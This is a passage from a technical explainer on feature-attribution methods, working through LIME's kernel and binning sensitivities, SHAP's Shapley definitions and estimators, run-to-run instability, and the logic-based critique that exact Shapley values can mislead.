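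Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what those coefficients are. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the results of the default version for tables settle on fixed values. For a very wide kernel and p bins the formula is short:

coefficient of feature j = p / (p − 1) · ( average output with feature j in the input's bin − average output overall )

The averages are over LIME's own samples. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty, which makes almost no difference at ordinary widths. At very narrow widths, the samples have so little total weight that the penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

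LIME gives a feature that the model ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's own effect. A small change to the model makes only a small change to the explanation.

But inputs in the same bins always get the same explanation, and inputs on either side of a boundary can get very different ones. In the lender's model, a better repayment history always helps the applicant. With four bins, an applicant whose repayment history is 0.49 gets a coefficient of −0.08, and one at 0.51 gets +0.08. Both coefficients are correct as comparisons with the other bins, but a reader who takes the sign as the direction of the effect will conclude that a better history hurts the first applicant.

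With five bins instead of four, both applicants fall in the middle bin. The average of the other bins then equals the average of their own, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same result with a linear model of ten features. For an input near the centre of the data, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

The choice of kernel width can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model uses. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied a modified version of LIME that uses the actual distance between points. They applied it to the model 10x1 − 10x2, which ignores the other eight features in the data. At a width of 1, the coefficients for x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features' effects on the model's output are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x2 fell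 to zero but the one for x1 did not.

The default version doesn't have this problem with linear models, because the width affects the coefficients only when the model is non-linear. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a non-linear model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as they varied the width. They recommend wide kernels, which avoid the range where this seems to happen. For the lender's applicant, though, LIME with a wide kernel attributes part of the prediction to an income record that had no effect on it.

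### Disagreement between runs

Because LIME draws its samples at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained an image classifier's prediction "Bernese mountain dog" three times with 100 samples each, and got three noticeably different sets of important patches. More samples would help, but each one requires another run of the model, and their equipment could process only about 100 in 20 seconds. In Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier analysis, the bound on the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

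BayLIME adds prior knowledge, such as explanations of similar inputs or the results of another explanation method. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights for all samples, its coefficient is

λ / (λ + αwn) · prior estimate + αwn / (λ + αwn) · LIME's estimate

n is the number of samples, w is their weight, α is the precision of their outputs, and λ is the number of samples the prior is worth. If λ equals αwn, each estimate counts for half. Random differences between runs then shrink by half, and so does the effect of the kernel width on LIME's estimate. But the coefficient also moves halfway towards the prior, whether or not the prior is true of the model. Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME was more consistent than LIME and more faithful, but the gain in faithfulness depends on having a good prior. A bad prior would make the runs agree just as well.

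*ABLE* (2025) lists several later variants of LIME that improve the sampling, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME explanations of four tree-based models scored between 0.80 and 0.83 for stability on the Telco dataset, and SHAP explanations scored higher.

The choice of parts that LIME switches on and off may matter more than the sampling. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scanned documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They divided the pages in several ways, using two standard superpixel methods (Quickshift and SLIC), a plain grid, and boxes around text found by character recognition. In the table, agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs. Insertion and deletion summarize the model's confidence as regions are added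 or removed, most important first.

| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

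Explanations generally needed fewer samples to stabilize when the input was divided into fewer regions, because the surrogate had fewer coefficients to estimate. The grid gave the most repeatable explanations, but the text boxes did better on both insertion and deletion. Stability across runs is useful, but it can result simply from dividing the input more coarsely.

More samples can't remove the dependence on kernel width either. The lender's example used all eight combinations, with no random sampling, and its top feature still changed when the kernel width did.

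### Finding a model's shortcuts

People often use LIME to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

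The snow covered large areas of those pictures. Telnoff and colleagues looked for a smaller cue, the identification codes printed on many of their documents. Earlier studies had shown that networks use these codes as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC superpixels ranked the code among its top five regions only 5 times, and on the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 pages where text boxes had succeeded. Even so, a user who used only superpixels would have missed the shortcut on most of those pages.

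Researchers have built models that use a feature but conceal it from LIME and SHAP, so a low score doesn't prove that a feature is unused.

### What the reported fit shows

LIME's library returns the surrogate's R² with each explanation, and many users read it as a measure of faithfulness. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for example, takes a high R² as a sign that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. It applied LIME to fault detection and energy use in buildings, repeating each explanation ten times with different random samples. The fault explanations were very consistent, but those for a neural network that predicted energy use varied more near the boundaries between building types. LIME also fitted that network poorly, because building type had a very non-linear effect on its predictions.

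A low R² indicates that the coefficients leave out much of what the model does on the samples. A high R² is harder to interpret because LIME computes it on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, a high score may only mean that the generated samples were too easy and uniform, or that the kernel gave almost all of them very low weights.

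In the lender's example, R² is 0.83 with equal weights and 0.84 at a width of 0.5, but the most important feature differs between the two explanations. In Telnoff and colleagues' results, the division with the highest R², 0.571, has the worst deletion score and the second-worst insertion score. SLIC has the lowest R², 0.218, but much better results on both.

A better-fitting surrogate only partly solves the problem. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents HF-LIME, which had significantly lower local error than LIME at the default width on data about diabetes and wine. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree. For the lender's applicant, a single extra term is enough:

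g = z1 + 0.8 · z2 + 0.5 · z3 − 0.8 · z1 · z2

This surrogate matches all eight scores exactly, so the kernel width no longer matters. The last term shows that the second income record adds nothing when the first is present. But the surrogate is no longer a simple list of importances, and with hundreds of words or patches it would have far too many such terms to read.

The library returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input, so users can also check for a gap like the one between 1.7 and 1.5. They can then delete a feature and compare the change in the model's output with the coefficient. At the default width, LIME's coefficient for the lender's second income record predicts a drop of 0.34, but deleting the record doesn't change the output.

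## SHAP: Shapley values and the ways of estimating them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features so that their shares add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a starting value. LIME's coefficients need not add up this way. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Its division rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way for a group of players to share what they earn together. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is what they earn.

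### The Shapley value

Suppose all features start absent and are added one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it is added. This credit depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The lender's model has three features, so there are six possible orders. Absent features are again set to zero.

| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
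|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The averages add up to 1.5, the applicant's score. The usual formula gives the same result by grouping the orders according to which features are already present:

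φi = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the set. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, list four axioms that single out this formula:

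- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two other functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

All four concern v, not the model itself. For example, the lender's model treats the two income records identically, but their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. This doesn't violate symmetry because the records hold different values for this applicant, so they add different amounts.

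Like LIME's coefficient, the second record's share of 0.4 is an average, not the effect of deleting the record from this applicant's file. Some researchers argue that even exact Shapley values mislead for reasons like this.

### What "absent" means

The axioms determine how to divide the output only after someone has chosen v, which is what the model is taken to output when some features are absent. The next table applies the same formula to the same applicant with three choices of v. In the last row, v is the model's average output when the absent values come from background data in which each feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, independently of the others.

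| Values for absent features | Starting value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, a typical successful applicant | 1.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average over background data | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Each row satisfies all four axioms, but the rows answer different questions because the applicant is compared with someone different in each row. In the last row, the first income record gets more than three times the share of the second, whereas LIME's default settings gave the two equal coefficients on similar data.

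Real features are rarely independent, and then there are two main ways to average over background data:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x's values for S, background values for the rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over cases X that match x on S

The interventional version fills in the absent features from the background data, whether or not those values are consistent with the known features, while the conditional version uses only consistent values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two definitions of v agree when the features are independent but can otherwise produce different Shapley values.

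Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model of two features, f(x1, x2) = x1. The model ignores x2. Both features are either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. For a case with x1 = x2 = 1, the calculation is:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither feature) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
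| v(x1 only) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2 only) | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(both features) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the conditional version, x2 gets half the credit although the model doesn't use it. Knowing x2 is enough to work out x1, so it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and the conditional v changes when x2 is known. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a non-zero conditional Shapley value doesn't show that the model depends on the feature.

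### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional version by assuming that features are independent. Other researchers tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake and that the interventional version is the right definition.

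They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, they set it to a value and leave the others as they would have been anyway. Observing that value instead would also give information about the other inputs. This reasoning requires only that the program computes its output from its inputs, so it needs no theory of how income and repayment history affect each other in the world.

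The usual objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible cases, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 in the two-feature example. This is harmless when the model is simply x1, but less so for a trained network. Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional version from the rules of probability, but their argument shows how to predict the output from partial information, not how to find which inputs the model uses.

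In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the interventional and conditional versions suit different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They then explained the model with body mass index as an additional feature. The interventional version gave body mass index zero importance because the model didn't use it. The conditional version gave it some importance and lowered the importance of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with them.

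Conditional Shapley values could help detect discrimination. If a lender leaves a sensitive feature out of a model, the model may still depend on it indirectly through correlated features, and a conditional Shapley value for the omitted feature could reveal that dependence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations could also reveal it.

They compared the two versions in two experiments. In the first, a logistic regression predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of the Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the other.

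The algebra makes this result almost inevitable. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is

φi = βi · (xi − average of xi)

where βi is the feature's coefficient. This is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average, and a logistic regression is linear in the log-odds of default. The experiment therefore tested the interventional values with the very operation that defines them. It does confirm that an applicant who relied on conditional values could spend effort on features the model ignores.

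In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from any correlated group. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated one. When they instead fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated features, the interventional ranking also spread credit across them.

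In the gene experiment, the conditional version was better at finding facts about the drug response but no more faithful to the Lasso, which gave the dropped genes no weight. Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is the better aim for most uses of explainable AI. The interventional version therefore has the stronger claim to faithfulness, with the reservation about impossible cases.

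### KernelSHAP and permutation sampling

The exact formula requires computing v for every combination of features, and each computation runs the model on every background row. Three features have 8 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. SHAP's documentation recommends exact calculation for fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background. The library has several faster methods for larger problems.

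KernelSHAP turns the calculation into a weighted regression much like LIME's. It looks for the shares φ that minimize

Σ k(S) · ( v(S) − φ0 − sum of φj for j in S )²

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weights as

k(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) )

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the empty set and the full set the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the surrogate must match the model there. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), programs can use a large constant such as a million instead.

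For three features, all six remaining combinations have a weight of 1/3, and the lender's surrogate is

g = 0.6 · z1 + 0.4 · z2 + 0.5 · z3

SHAP's surrogate is exact for the applicant and for someone with all zeros, but too low by 0.4 for four of the six combinations in between. Without the second income record, for instance, it predicts 1.1 when the model gives 1.5. LIME's surrogate with equal weights had the same three coefficients plus a constant of 0.2, and was wrong by 0.2 everywhere. SHAP's surrogate can therefore match the model exactly for the applicant without imitating it well nearby.

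The coefficients match here because no interaction in the lender's model involves more than two features. They would differ for a model that outputs 1 if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. The Shapley weights give each condition 1/3, while equal weights give each 1/4 and leave the remaining 1/4 of the output unassigned.

KernelSHAP also weights combinations differently from LIME, which gives the most weight to those close to the full input. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to combinations that are nearly complete or nearly empty, even though the nearly empty ones are far from the input being explained. With ten features, a combination with one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of one with five.

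When there are too many combinations to try, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of them, so the result is an estimate. Its advantage is that every run of the model helps estimate all the shares at once. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared a regression of this kind with averaging over randomly chosen orders. The regression was much more accurate for two decision trees, a dense one that used ten features and a sparse one that used only 3 of 100.

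Permutation SHAP works with orders of features instead of combinations. It picks a random order, adds the features one by one, and then adds them again in the reverse order. For the lender's applicant, the order x1, x2, x3 gives credits of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the reverse order gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The averages, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, are the exact Shapley values. According to SHAP's documentation, one pair of orders is enough for any model whose interactions involve at most two features at a time. Other models need more random orders for a good estimate, although the averaged credits add up to the correct total after every pair.

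### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data consist of decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and return the value stored at the end of the path. TreeSHAP uses this structure to compute Shapley values without trying every combination of features. It has two versions, which compute different quantities.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact interventional Shapley values with respect to a set of background rows. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a complete proof that it does so. The running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000.

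Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data because each tree stores how many training cases went down each branch. At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases.

These counts depend on the order of the splits, so two trees that always give the same output can get different explanations. Suppose a tree returns 1 if an applicant has both a steady job and a clean payment record, and 0 otherwise. Of its 100 training cases, 40 had both, 10 had only the job, 10 had only the clean record and 40 had neither. The tree can split on either feature first, and because the data are symmetrical, they give no basis for preferring one order. For an applicant with both, the output is 1 and the average is 0.4, so SHAP divides the difference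 of 0.6 between the two features.

| Method | Steady job | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about the job first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about the record first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, all 100 cases as background | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the tree that splits on the job first, if only the job is known, the calculation follows the "steady job" branch, where 40 of the 50 cases had a clean record, and returns 0.8. If only the clean record is known, the calculation still reaches the job split first and returns 0.5, because half of all training cases had a steady job. The conditional answer would again be 0.8, because 40 of the 50 people with clean records had a steady job. The method therefore accounts for the correlation in only one direction, which depends on the order of the splits.

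The applicant's "main reason" therefore depends on a detail that never affects a decision. An explanation of the program's internal steps could reasonably mention which question came first, but SHAP values are supposed to divide up the output, so the difference is an artefact. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge the inconsistency and report that the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is so efficient. Their own algorithm makes it 1.06 to 10.59 times faster on ordinary processors for a set of XGBoost models, a popular kind of tree model. The SHAP library calls XGBoost's code for these explanations, so it also runs faster, but it still computes the same quantity.

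| Estimator | What it computes | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Interventional values for the given background rows | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Interventional values for the given background rows | Only if it uses every combination |
| Permutation SHAP | Interventional values for the given background rows | After one pair of orders if interactions involve at most two features; otherwise an estimate |
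| Interventional TreeSHAP | Interventional values for the given background rows | Yes |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Values based on the training counts stored in the tree | Yes |

In this table, "exact" means exact for the quantity in the middle column. The documentation of *permshap*, an R function, describes its results as exact "with respect to the selected background data", so different background rows would give a different exact answer.

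The library's main interface chooses an algorithm to suit the model and the data unless the user names one. SHAP's documentation lists exact, permutation and tree algorithms among the options but not KernelSHAP, which users have to call separately. Since version 0.47, SHAP has by default explained tree models with the interventional version of the tree algorithm if the user supplies background data, and with the path-dependent version otherwise. Omitting the background data, which is an optional argument, therefore changes the definition of the explanation as well as its precision.

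For an XGBoost model with two classes, the default SHAP values add up to the log-odds, not the probability, so a SHAP value of 0.5 doesn't mean that a feature raised the probability by 50 percentage points. SHAP can explain the probability directly, but for trees only the interventional version can do this.

### Variation between runs

KernelSHAP and permutation SHAP usually use a random sample of background rows, so repeating the calculation can change the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much it changes. They used four datasets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit (a larger set of borrowers), a survey of incomes and a set of diabetes patients. On each, they trained five kinds of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. Keeping the model and input fixed, they explained each prediction five times,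 using a different sample of 100 background rows each time.

The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs agreed on the three most important features. In one run, they were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The table gives the overall rates for KernelSHAP and the FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks. The middle columns show pairs of runs that disagreed, and the last shows cases in which the top feature differed among the five runs.

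| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature | Cases whose top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Income | 9,192 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the two small datasets, most changes affected the second or third place. On Give Me Some Credit, two thirds of borrowers would have got a different main reason from at least one of the five runs. The neural networks often varied more than the tree-based models, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of all models.

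The same explanations looked stable when Hwang and colleagues measured the numerical distance between them. Almost no pair was further apart than their benchmark, which was based on dividing a total of 0.4 among the features at random. That benchmark is easy to meet for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers had defaulted and many attributions were small. But the contrast is also partly real, because a tiny change can reorder features that have nearly equal shares. The amounts may then be fairly accurate even though the top-ranked feature is wrong.

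The variation may also come from KernelSHAP's sampling of feature combinations, which it does when there are too many to try. Hwang and colleagues found that the library's seed did not control this sampling, so they don't attribute all the variation to the random background rows. For KernelSHAP, this mainly affects German Credit, which has 16 features and 65,536 combinations, of which each run used at most 1,024. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so the same limit covered every combination.

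Their results with larger backgrounds fit this account. On Diabetes, the disagreement rounded to zero once the explanations used all 313 training rows, because no step of the computation was random any more. On German Credit, even with all 790 rows, about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks still disagreed on the top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the disagreement for the FT-Transformer from 49% to 19%.

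A common shortcut is to summarize the background data with K-Means, which groups similar rows and uses one representative for each group. This made the runs much more consistent, but it moved the explanations away from those based on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-Means explanations had a different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random samples. The representatives need not be real borrowers, and averaging the model's output over them defines a different v from the one the full data defines.

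The comparison is less clear for the neural networks than for the decision tree, because some of the networks' sampled and full-data explanations came from separate runs in which the models' reconstructed outputs differed. So the background can't account for the whole gap in the networks' explanations.

Another method, Compress Then Explain, selects rows that together resemble the full data. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it lowered the share of pairs that disagreed about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Explanations of confident predictions on that dataset sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

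Retraining can also change an explanation, because the model itself changes. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally had a larger effect than resampling the background on the two small datasets, and a smaller effect on the two large ones. Zhu and colleagues examine how much a few additional training cases with unknown outcomes could change the values at a tree's leaves. If 20 of the 50 cases at a leaf belong to the class in question, two more cases could put the proportion between 20/52 and 22/52. Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of such proportions, so Zhu and colleagues can compute a range for every feature instead of a single number.

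Hwang and colleagues likewise recommend repeating the calculation and reporting the spread. For the German Credit applicant, the credit amount's share ranged from 0.018 to 0.088 and its rank from first to sixth. Repetition is slow, however. Explaining the 9,000 borrowers once, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

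## The dispute over whether Shapley values mislead

Using more background data makes SHAP's estimates steadier and brings them closer to the exact Shapley values. Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have argued in a series of papers that even the exact values can mislead. They judge SHAP by using logic to determine which features are enough to guarantee a prediction.

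### Features that guarantee a prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It must be minimal, so that dropping any feature removes the guarantee. Anchors are a related kind of rule that only has to hold for most inputs. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

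The approval of the lender's applicant at (1, 0.8, 1) has two abductive explanations. The values of x1 and x3 guarantee a score of 1.5, and those of x2 and x3 guarantee at least 1.3, both above the threshold of 1.2. The two income records, x1 and x2, guarantee only 1.0 without the repayment history, x3, and no single feature is enough. All three features are relevant because each appears in at least one of the explanations.

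Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, give three reasons for treating irrelevant features as unimportant. First, simpler explanations are better. Second, if explanations could include superfluous features, a list of every feature would always count as an explanation. Third, once the features in an abductive explanation are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction. They add that a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature.

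### A zero for the feature that decides

The argument against SHAP then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Relevant features have some importance for a prediction, and irrelevant features have none.
2. A measure of importance should therefore give zero to irrelevant features and to no others.
3. For some models, exact SHAP scores give zero to a relevant feature and a non-zero score to an irrelevant one.
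4. SHAP scores can therefore mislead people who read them as measures of importance.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) supports the third premise with a two-feature model. Each feature is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

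The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees that output, so x1 is the only relevant feature. The SHAP calculation needs the average output for each set of known features. This is 0.75 when neither is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are. The scores are

x1: ½ · (1 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1.25) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

x2: ½ · (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 1/4

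The Shapley value of x1 is zero because it averages two opposite effects. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after x2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. Sampling error does not cause the zero, and interventional and conditional scores give the same result because the two features are independent.

The scores also depend on outputs that the model returns only when x1 is not 1. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces two of these outputs, −0.5 and 1.5, with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α can be any number except zero. The score of x1 is still 0 and the score of x2 is α. With α = 10, the two outputs are −59 and 21, and the irrelevant feature, x2, scores 10, although the model still returns 1 whenever x1 is 1.

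*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a less abstract example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student does. The model returns 1 for every honours student. For other students, it returns 0 if they don't study arts, and 4 or 7 if they do, depending on whether they come from a rural or an urban household. For an urban honours student in the sciences, the exact SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for household and −0.5 for field of study, even though changing field would not change any honours student's prediction.

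### Whether relevance is the right test

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic, so a defender of SHAP has to reject one of the first two. The obvious reply is that SHAP scores divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and have nothing to do with guarantees. In the college example, the average prediction is about 1.42 for all students and 0.5 for science students, so field of study is a sensible part of the explanation for this student's below-average prediction.

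The Shapley axioms support the defender's position. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any set, but a feature with a score of zero can still add something to some sets. In the two-feature model, x1 changes the expected output whether it is added first or second, and x2 changes it when x1 is unknown. Neither is a dummy, so both scores satisfy the axioms.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider a version of this reply. They acknowledge that some attribution tools aim to rank features by importance, not to select a sufficient set, but answer that the ranking is wrong too, because irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones. This assumes that a correct ranking must respect relevance, which is the point in dispute.

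The critics' better answer rests on what SHAP's supporters have promised. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, whose work SHAP builds on, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Many users also read a zero as "no influence". A college administrator who did so would wrongly conclude that honours status made no difference to the model's prediction for the student. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) add that nobody has proved that Shapley values capture any specific property of an explanation.

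Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik (2025), whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its wide use and its contributions to discoveries in science and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. They are right that popularity doesn't refute a counterexample, though a counterexample doesn't show that any particular discovery was wrong.

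The critics have had a mixed reception. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation* in 2023. Its authors disclose this and recommend reading the public reviews. *Explainability is Not a Game* appeared in 2024 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

*Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), by an outside critic, raises a similar worry about averages with a different argument. It accepts that SHAP provably does the right thing for models that add up one term per feature. For complex models, it argues, the scores average over so many combinations of features that they no longer mean anything useful.

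Whether a feature is relevant depends on what counts as the same prediction. Suppose the lender wants to explain the applicant's exact score of 1.5, not the approval. Only x1 and x3 together guarantee that score, so x2 becomes irrelevant. If a difference of 0.2 doesn't matter, x2 and x3 together are also enough, so x2 is relevant again. For numerical outputs, the critics let the user set this tolerance, so their test also depends on a choice that can reverse the answer.

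### How far the counterexamples reach

The cancellation in the two-feature model, which looks contrived, also occurs in an ordinary kind of model. In one example from *A Refutation*, all features are 0 or 1, and the model returns x1 when x3 is 0 and x2 when x3 is 1. At (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.125, 0.375 and 0, so x3 gets zero although it determines which feature the model returns. This happens because its effects cancel. Learning that x3 is 1 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5 if only x1 is known, but raises it from 0.75 to 1 if only x2 is known.

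Létoffé and colleagues also constructed a continuous model, since these models could be criticized for jumping between a few fixed outputs. In the continuous model, both features range from 0 to 2 and the output is 1 whenever x1 is exactly 1. At (1, 1), x1 again scores 0 and x2 scores 0.25. The model is also Lipschitz continuous, so there is a limit to how steeply its output can change. They report similar failures even in smooth models, which can be differentiated any number of times.

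To find out how common the failures are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 cases. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values* they emphasize the share of functions with at least one failure. The last column below shows their count of failures divided by the number of cases. This is an upper limit on the share of cases with a failure, because one case can contain several.

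| Failure | Functions with at least one | Share of all cases, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.5% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% | 0.5% |

Small non-zero scores for irrelevant features are therefore normal, but complete reversals like the one in the two-feature example are rare. *A Refutation* proves that functions with such reversals exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. It also gives lower bounds on how many there are, but it calls these bounds fairly loose, and they give little indication of how common the functions are. With five features, the bound guarantees only 14 functions in which a relevant feature scores zero, out of about 4.3 billion.

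A list of all possible functions isn't a sample of the models that people train, but Huang and Marques-Silva also built decision trees from six benchmark datasets with yes-or-no features. No relevant feature scored zero in any of these trees. However, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for between 3.1% and 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half of inputs on three of the six. For anyone who accepts relevance as the test, misleading rankings are therefore a greater practical concern than relevant features that score zero.

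### Corrected SHAP scores

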